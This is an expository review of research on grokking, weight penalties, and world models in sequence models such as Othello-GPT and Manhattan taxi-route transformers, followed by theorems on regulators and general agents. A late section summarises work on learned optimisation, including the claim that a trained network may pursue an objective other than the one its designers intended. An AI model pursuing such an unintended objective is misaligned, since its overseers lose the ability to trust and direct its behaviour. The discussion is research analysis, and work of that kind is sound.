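Networks also generalised without the delay when training left out changes that only scaled up the scores. The same happened when each number arrived as a random string of 14 binary digits instead of having its own input unit, because this made the sums harder to memorise. So the delay depends on the form of the input as well as on the task.

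Other researchers attribute the delay to a change from "lazy" learning, in which a network fits its examples without changing its internal features much, to learning new features. Gning and Dohmatob (2026) analyse a related, mathematically solvable case in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*. Their network receives one faint feature that always indicates the right answer and hundreds of irrelevant features that match some training answers by chance. It quickly fits the training examples using the irrelevant features and learns the faint one later, even with no penalty.

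In this model, a strong penalty can prevent the network from learning the reliable feature. The network multiplies the feature by two weights in succession. If the feature's strength is 0.01 and it must contribute 1 to the output, the weights must multiply to 100, so the sum of their squares is at least 10² + 10² = 200. If the feature were ten times stronger, the minimum would be 20. A penalty on weights therefore favours a rule only if the rule can work with small weights.

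*Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) goes further and reproduces a delayed, abrupt improvement in networks that never had a memorising solution. It suggests that "grokking" may cover several different phenomena, which seems likely given how many mechanisms can produce the same learning curve. But these rival accounts mainly explain why generalisation comes late. Varma's account is more convincing on ungrokking, because a change in the relative efficiency of memorising and the rule would explain why a network drops a rule that still works.

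### What later experiments changed

Work since 2025 has confirmed that the penalty, where there is one, strongly affects grokking. Manir and Rupa (2026), in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, compared networks of different depths and designs and found that the strength of the penalty was the main influence on whether and when networks grokked. Kim (2026), in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, predicted that halving a weak penalty would double the delay, and the delay in modular addition followed this pattern.

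Manir and Rupa also found that generalisation began at a consistent total weight size, but this does not hold for every kind of penalty. *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (2025) describes networks that grokked under a penalty on the absolute values of the weights instead of their squares. The sum of the squared weights rose as these networks generalised. So networks can find the rule under different penalties, and a mechanism that keeps one penalty low may not keep another low.

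Song and Ye varied the size of the network, which is a more direct limit on hardware. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), they trained small transformers on division modulo a prime number. They first tested their networks on random answers and found that they could store about 0.785 bits per weight. For the prime 113, half of the division table has 6,328 examples, and an arbitrary answer takes about 6.85 bits, so a network would need about 55,000 weights to memorise them all. The smallest networks that succeeded on both training and new examples had slightly fewer weights than this. These networks did not have room to memorise every answer, so they must have used something more compact.

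Somewhat larger networks had enough room to memorise but still generalised immediately. Grokking began only in networks large enough to memorise faster than they could learn the rule. Across ten primes, the network size at which memorising and learning the rule were equally fast predicted almost perfectly which primes needed larger networks to grok, although grokking began in networks about a third smaller than predicted. Varma's account requires networks to learn the rule more slowly than they memorise, and Song and Ye show that whether they do depends on their size. Limited hardware can therefore lead a network straight to the rule, whereas a network with ample hardware can memorise first, even if it later replaces what it memorised.

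More data usually helps too, but not always. *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization* (2026) cites experiments on parity in which networks generalised from small datasets but failed to learn a larger one in the time available.

Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for similar changes at ten stages in the training of a large language model with 7 billion weights. The model learned different groups of texts at different times, and its performance on related test questions improved only later, with a longer delay for texts it had learned later. It sends each input through a few of its many specialised subnetworks, called "experts". After it had learned a set of texts, the routes that different texts took became more alike, which fits the idea that it was replacing separate memories with shared processing. The evidence is indirect, however. The model saw most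 texts only about once, so a low error on a text need not mean that the model had memorised it. The study also did not vary any resource.

Circular codes for numbers also appear in larger models that do ordinary addition. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) proposes that language models represent a number as a position on a helix, which combines the number's size with its place on circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100. The place on the circle that repeats every 10 gives the last digit. The paper does not show that a penalty on weights produced this code.

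### What a weight penalty measures

The efficiency account is relevant to animals only if the size of a network's weights resembles a resource that animals are short of. Weight size doesn't resemble time, because a transformer with a fixed number of layers takes as many steps to recall a memorised sum as to calculate one. It doesn't resemble energy use on an ordinary computer either, since multiplying by 0.1 takes about as much energy as multiplying by 10. It is more like energy use in a brain, where a stronger connection causes larger currents that the cell has to use energy to reverse. But the brain uses this energy only when signals arrive, whereas the penalty on weight size applies whether or not the network is using the weight.

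The penalty is also a poor measure of the number of neurons, because it can favour using more units, whereas scarce hardware would favour fewer. Hinton noticed this when he used such a penalty in his family network. A unit with a weight of 2 adds 4 to the sum of squares, but two units with weights of 1 can do the same job and add only 2.

In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained networks on addition modulo 31 in two ways, one of which evened out how strongly training acted on each neuron. Both networks learned the circular method, but they differed greatly in the number of neurons and only a little in the size of the weights.

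| | Standard training | Evened-out training |
|---|---|---|
| Effective number of neurons, out of 256 | 154 | 254 |
| Accuracy on new sums | 99.8% | 97.6% |

The total size of the weights differed by only a few per cent between the two kinds of network. The kind that used fewer neurons learned subtraction about twice as fast, largely by using the spare ones, while the other kind was more robust when the researchers deleted neurons at random. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports a similar difference in frequencies. Simple networks with one hidden layer used about half as many frequencies as there are numbers, which would be 56 for addition modulo 113, whereas transformers used far fewer. Training can therefore select a compact rule without selecting the most compact way of carrying it out.

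Weight size is the closest equivalent to memory in these networks, because a network needs larger weights to store more unrelated facts. A shortage of memory therefore favours the rule, provided there are enough training examples that memorising them would take larger weights than the rule does. Once a network has learned the rule, it needs no further examples. With too few examples to begin with, memorising takes smaller weights, so a shortage of data favours memorising.

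### What the points on the circle stand for

The circular method groups inputs with the same answer. Each answer is the sum of 113 different pairs, and once the network has combined a and b, it represents all 113 pairs by the same point. The 12,769 pairs therefore lead to 113 intermediate states, which is the kind of saving Schulz had in mind. The mechanism that this method replaced is less clear. Varma and colleagues admit that they do not understand how these networks memorise, so calling the earlier mechanism a lookup table is only an analogy.

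The points depend only on the two numbers in the current input, so they are not representations in the weak sense. The weights do preserve something from training, but so do the weights of a network that has memorised its examples.

It is harder to decide whether the points are representations in the strong sense. They guide the network's answers, and they could be systematically wrong. If a fault moved the point for 50 to where the point for 51 should be, at all five frequencies, every sum involving 50 would come out one too high, whereas a fault in one entry of a table would spoil only one sum. Nanda and colleagues removed frequencies instead of shifting them, so they did not observe this pattern, but it follows from the mechanism they found.

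The points have nothing outside the network to stand for. The network's 113 symbols are not connected to quantities of anything, whereas moves in a board game describe a position on a board. Hinton's network had the same limitation, since it was given only names and relationships, not the people themselves. He avoided the question of whether a unit means "old" by listing the people for whom it is active. The list is enough to explain how the network works, but it leaves open whether the unit represents age.

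As with the parity machine, connecting the network to a robot could change the answer. If the robot moved around a circular track with 113 stations, *a* could be its current station and *b* the number of stations it was about to move. The point for *a* + *b* would then stand for the station where it should stop. The weights would be the same as before and require the same resources, but the mechanism that requires fewer resources would now contain a representation in the strong sense.

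## Board positions and world models inside sequence models

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer, the type of network that learned modular addition, to add legal moves to lists of moves from a board game. They wanted to know whether it would encode the position on the board or rely on statistical patterns in the moves.

### Learning Othello from lists of moves

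In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. The network, Othello-GPT, received only the sequence of squares played, each represented by an arbitrary symbol. Its input did not show that the squares form a grid or that discs have colours.

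After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, the network's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Li and colleagues then trained another copy without the games that began with a single opening move, one of four possible, which removed a quarter of all possible games. This copy's top prediction was illegal 0.02% of the time in games it could not have memorised.

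That result rules out a lookup table of games. The researchers then used probes, small classifiers trained to predict a feature of the situation from a network's internal activity. A probe that could only add up weighted activity misclassified more than 20% of squares. A probe with a hidden layer misclassified as few as 1.7%. It misclassified about 26% when applied to an untrained network, so the probe alone could not account for the low error.

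A probe can also find information that the network never uses. Li and colleagues therefore altered the network's internal activity until the probe's output showed a different disc on one square, then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. Over 1,000 positions, the network averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 without the change. The method worked just as well on boards that no legal game could produce (0.06 errors instead of 2.59). The network's predictions therefore depend on this activity in much the way that legal moves depend on the board.

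### What later studies added

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, explained why the simpler probe had failed. The network encodes each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, not as black or white. Suppose a unit's activity is +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours". On black's turn +1 means a black disc, and on white's turn it means a white one, so no fixed weight on that unit can give the colour. A simple probe worked with the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", and adding a fixed pattern of activity was enough to change the network's representation of a square.

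Yuan and Søgaard (*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, 2025) trained seven kinds of language model on Othello and found that they learned very similar board features. *Emergent World Beliefs* (2025), which extends this work to poker, describes similar results in chess, where changing the pieces encoded in the network predictably shifts its moves. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) points out that using a separate probe for each square misses some of the structure, because squares and colours are distinct concepts.

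Researchers often use "world model" for any internal state from which one could reconstruct the hidden situation. *MetaOthello* (2026) distinguishes this from a model that predicts how the situation will change, which is the sense used here. The Othello experiments mainly establish the first kind of world model. The board code is a good candidate for a representation in the strong sense, because changing it changes the predictions as a change to the board would. It is unclear whether the code is also a representation in the weak sense, because a transformer can use the whole list of moves at every step, and that list already determines the board.

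### Many local rules

A network could compute the board with one general procedure that follows each line of discs, or with many rules that each apply to a small area. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* reports evidence for many local rules. One such rule might mark B4 as captured whenever a player has just moved to A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied, which is often but not always right. The analysis could not rule out that the network also uses a single succinct algorithm. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) uses decision trees to describe what individual neurons respond to. It also describes the network as first updating the board code and then using it to find legal moves, so local rules and a board code can coexist.

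Local rules need not take much storage either. Once the board is known, a move is legal if a line from an empty square contains one or more of the opponent's discs followed by one of the player's own. The board has only 960 such patterns, not counting those that start from the four central squares, which are occupied from the beginning. A transformer reuses the same weights for each move in the list, but not for each square of the board. To use a general rule about lines, it would need a copy for each square and direction, or extra steps to apply one copy repeatedly. A commenter on *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* therefore doubts that a few general rules would need fewer resources, and suspects that local ones are close to the best this kind of network can do.

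### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Predicting legal moves can be a very weak test of a world model. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until all are full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks a column at random and keeps no record of earlier moves makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

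Vafa and colleagues proposed two stricter tests based on the Myhill–Nerode theorem, which showed that the parity machine needs two states. The compression test checks whether a network accepts the same continuations after two histories that lead to the same state. The distinction test checks whether the network separates histories that lead to different states.

Vafa and colleagues tried these tests on transformers that had learned to continue taxi routes through Manhattan, each written as a start, a destination and a series of turns such as "north" or "southwest". One transformer trained on shortest routes, a second on routes that would be shortest if street lengths were slightly different, and a third on random walks. All three nearly always predicted a legal turn, and the first found the true shortest route for 97% of new trips. But their compression scores were only 0.10, 0.05 and 0.50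 out of 1. When the researchers drew a map from routes that the third transformer produced, it contained streets running in impossible directions.

The defects mattered when a trip left its planned route. With 10% of turns replaced by random legal ones, the shortest-route network completed 8% of trips, while the random-walk network completed all of them. The random-walk network's completion rate fell to 74% when 75% of turns were replaced. In Othello, a network trained on random games passed both tests, but one trained on championship games did badly on them, although the two had scored similarly on ordinary tests.

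### A street map beneath the errors

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found a largely accurate map inside the random-walk network. For 99.6% of intersections, when the taxi was there, they could tell from the network's activity at least 90% of the time. They could also tell which intersection a turn would lead to for 89% of legal turns at intersections kept out of the probe's training. The network therefore has internal states that predict the effect of a move, as a world model should.

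To test whether the network uses these states, the researchers changed its encoded position to another intersection one turn from the destination. The network then chose the correct turn for the new position in 93% of 200 trials, compared with 8% when they inserted a random intersection. Like a desert ant, the network also keeps track of its position as it moves. Erasing the network's record of recent positions made its current position harder to read, but erasing its record of recent turns did not. A separate signal encodes the direction of the destination. Without this signal, the network still made legal turns but rarely reached distant places.

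The reconstructed map looked so bad because the network's codes for more than 4,500 intersections overlap. On unusual trips, especially long ones still far from their destination, the signal for the true intersection weakens and another can dominate. The network then makes a turn that is legal at the other intersection but not at the true one. When Beckmann and colleagues kept strengthening the correct signal, the share of routes without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and success with detours rose from 63% to 72%. This is good evidence that many failures came from losing track of position rather than from a bad map. It doesn't explain all of them, since more than a quarter of the detour trips still failed.

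Intersections with the same legal turns have similar codes, so mixing them up often does no immediate harm. The network doesn't seem to be short of dimensions for telling them apart, since 90% of the variation among the codes lies in 244 of the 1,600 available.

### Orbits without gravity

A network could predict a planet's path from either Kepler's description of its ellipse or Newton's law of gravity, so accurate predictions do not reveal which it has learned. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested what a network had learned by seeing how it extrapolated from a small amount of new information. Their transformer predicted orbits very accurately, but when they adapted it to predict forces, its answers fitted a nonsensical law instead of Newton's.

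*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) attributes part of the failure to the form of the input. The transformer received positions as separate symbols, which do not show which places are close together, so it had to learn the layout of space itself. A larger vocabulary of symbols or a larger network made this harder. The failure therefore may not show that training on prediction, in general, fails to teach physical laws.

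The two networks that drew the same skull differ in a similar way. Kumar and colleagues found that changing a single weight in the evolved network tended to alter one meaningful feature, such as how far the mouth was open, whereas changing one in the trained network distorted unrelated parts of the picture. They call the trained network's organisation a "fractured entangled representation". This difference would affect how much a network had to relearn to draw a new picture.

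### What good control requires

Other researchers have tried to prove that success requires a model, whatever the mechanism. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) consider a regulator whose response, together with a system's state, determines an outcome. The regulator is optimal if it makes the outcomes as uniform as possible by minimizing their entropy. They proved that the simplest optimal regulator always gives the same response to the same state.

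The proof considers a regulator that responds to one state in two ways with different outcomes. Suppose a pilot repeatedly meets the same gust and corrects for it 75% of the time, and the plane stays level when the pilot corrects and tilts otherwise. The entropy of the outcome is 0.81 bits. Always correcting reduces it to zero, so mixing the two responses was not optimal. If two responses lead to the same outcome, the regulator can drop one of them without changing the entropy. The result is a function from states to responses, which Conant and Ashby call a model.

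This is much less than their title suggests. They concede that some optimal regulators are not models in this sense and dismiss those as unnecessarily complex, but the only complexity their proof removes is needless variation in the response. It does not account for time, energy or memory. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, adds that the proof assumes the regulator has perfect information about the system, so a device that just copies its input could count as a model. Even a constant response can count as one, so the triviality worry applies here too.

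### Agents that can reach many goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved a stronger result in *General agents contain world models*, partly in answer to Brooks's view that the world is its own best model. They assume a world with a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, and fixed probabilities of moving between them. The agent observes the state completely, has at least two actions and does not choose at random. For any goal made up of at most n successive subgoals, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible.

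The proof recovers the probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose a stiff door opens on 80% of attempts, and an observer has a robot bet on its next ten attempts by pressing one of two buttons. Red wins if the door opens at most k times, and blue wins if it opens more than k times. When k is 7, red wins 32% of the time, so a good robot presses blue. When k is 8, red wins 62% of the time, so it presses red. From the switch at k = 8, the observer can infer that the door opens on about 80% of attempts.

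An agent that sometimes chooses badly gives a less exact answer. If p is the true probability, the error of the estimate is at most

√[2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

For the door, with n = 101 and δ = 0.1, this is 0.06. The estimate improves as the agent handles longer goals or fails less often. Richens and colleagues tried a version of the method on agents in a random world with 20 states and five actions. Although these agents failed completely at some goals, the average error shrank as the goals got longer, at about the rate the theorem predicts.

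The result does not apply to agents that care only about the next state. Richens and colleagues proved that such an agent can be optimal even though its choices reveal nothing definite about the probabilities. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the main theorem to agents that choose at random or cannot see the whole state, if δ is below one half. For agents that cannot see the whole state, his proof uses one that moves at random after its first choice. This is optimal only because the goals have no deadline, and he notes that a time penalty might make the result false.

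These theorems concern what an agent must be able to do, and they don't compare the resources that different mechanisms use. The observer needs only the agent's choices, so the same calculation would work on a lookup table with the right action for every goal and history. In this sense, two mechanisms that make the same choices in every situation "contain" the same world model. Richens and colleagues accept that their theorem doesn't show that an agent uses the model, for instance to plan. The theorem does count against the idea that an agent could become general without acquiring the information in a world model, but it doesn't specify how the agent stores that information.

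### When stored information has a price

Wentworth also repaired the older theorem by adding a penalty for using memory. His regulator receives information in two stages and must store what it will need from the first. The second stage can present it with many different decisions. If the regulator decides optimally and stores as little as possible, what it stores must correspond exactly to the probabilities of the system's possible states, given the information from the first stage.

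Suppose a robot sees one of eight equally likely images. After four of them, its charger is 90% likely to be in the left room, and after the other four, 60%. Storing the image takes 3 bits, but storing which probability applies takes only 1. If the robot later just has to choose a room, it should go left in either case, so it doesn't need to store anything. If the left room is sometimes so hard to reach that the trip is worthwhile only when the charger is more than 75% likely to be there, the robot needs to store which probability applies.

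The stored bit is by construction a representation in the weak sense, because the second stage does not supply the information the bit records. Scarce memory forces the regulator to discard everything else about the image, much as merging histories reduced the parity machine to two states. The regulator keeps the bit because it faces a variety of later decisions. Wentworth's theorem therefore links a resource constraint to an internal model, but it applies only to a regulator that is already optimal and uses the least possible memory, and trained networks need not meet either condition.

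### Short programs and fast programs

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues ask when training will produce a network that itself searches for good actions. They define an optimiser as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. A system's input-output behaviour is not enough to tell whether it is an optimiser. A bottle cap, for example, reliably keeps water in a bottle without searching for anything. Instead of searching, a network can use heuristics, which are stored rules that link situations to suitable actions.

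They argue that a limit on description length favours a compact general procedure such as search, which can replace a long list of what to do in each situation. A limit on running time, they argue, favours stored heuristics, because search has to examine many possibilities whenever it runs.

Vafa's Manhattan has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. A table listing the best turn for every combination of current intersection and destination would have about 21 million entries, and looking up each turn would take one step. A map needs only one entry per street, but a program searching it might have to check all 9,846 streets before each turn. The table below counts each step as one unit and ignores the storage for the search program.

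| Price of each stored entry | Table of turns | Map with search |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 units | 2,099 | 9,847 |
| 0.001 units | 20,977 | 9,856 |

As with the multiplication devices, a tenfold rise in the price of storage reverses the ranking.

Planning by search usually needs a world model, but a system can have a world model without searching. The random-walk taxi network combines its map with a rough direction to the destination, and the mechanisms that Beckmann and colleagues found do not compare complete routes. This method takes few computational steps, though training on random walks did little to reward finding the best route anyway.

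Hubinger and colleagues say that a penalty on running time may discourage a network from searching, but that if it searches anyway, the penalty may favour an objective that is quick to calculate over the one its designers intended. A network can still look ahead when its running time is short. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied the network inside the chess engine Leela, which has a fixed number of layers to assess a position. They found that the network represents its best future moves, and that in some positions its choice of move depends heavily on these representations.

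### Changing the size, the data and the objective

Each transformer layer is a processing step, so using fewer layers limits running time. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) found that even a one-layer Othello network encodes the board, and that the encoding is stronger in deeper networks. This fits the idea that limited running time disfavours detailed internal models, but extra layers also add weights, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of time.

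Experiments on network width have had mixed results. In *Higher Embedding Dimension Creates a Stronger World Model*, Bhalla, Fan and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to sort lists by swapping neighbouring items. Very narrow networks were already accurate, but wider ones encoded the order of the items more faithfully and consistently. In the orbit experiments, by contrast, enlarging the network damaged the spatial map.

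Beckmann and colleagues compared five taxi networks. In the table, "wide" means 1,600 dimensions, "medium" 768 and "narrow" 384. The medium network has 12 layers and the others have 48.

| Training | Width | Intersections reliably encoded | Next intersection identified | Success with detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | Medium | 12.7% | 23.5% | 0% |
| Varied shortest routes | Wide | 17.1% | 12.2% | 0.2% |
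| Random walks | Wide | 99.6% | 89.2% | 63.1% |
| Random walks | Narrow | 99.7% | 81.9% | 77.5% |
| Random walks, also predicting its next internal state | Narrow | 99.9% | 94.8% | 78.5% |

The training data made by far the largest difference. The second and third networks had the same design, but only the one trained on random walks encoded the map well. That network also trained on about three times as many routes, so the kind of route may not fully explain the difference. Distinguishing every intersection does little to help a network trained only on efficient routes, which can do its usual task very well without a good map.

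The narrow networks still encoded the map. They encoded intersections in later layers, which suggests that they made up for limited width by using more steps. They also lost track of their position less often. Also training the networks to predict the next internal state improved the encoding of streets at the same width, perhaps because streets determine where each turn leads.

None of these experiments penalised description length while holding running time fixed, or the reverse. The taxi networks would suit such a test, because Beckmann's measurements can distinguish a network with a poor map from one that has a good map but fails to track its position on it.
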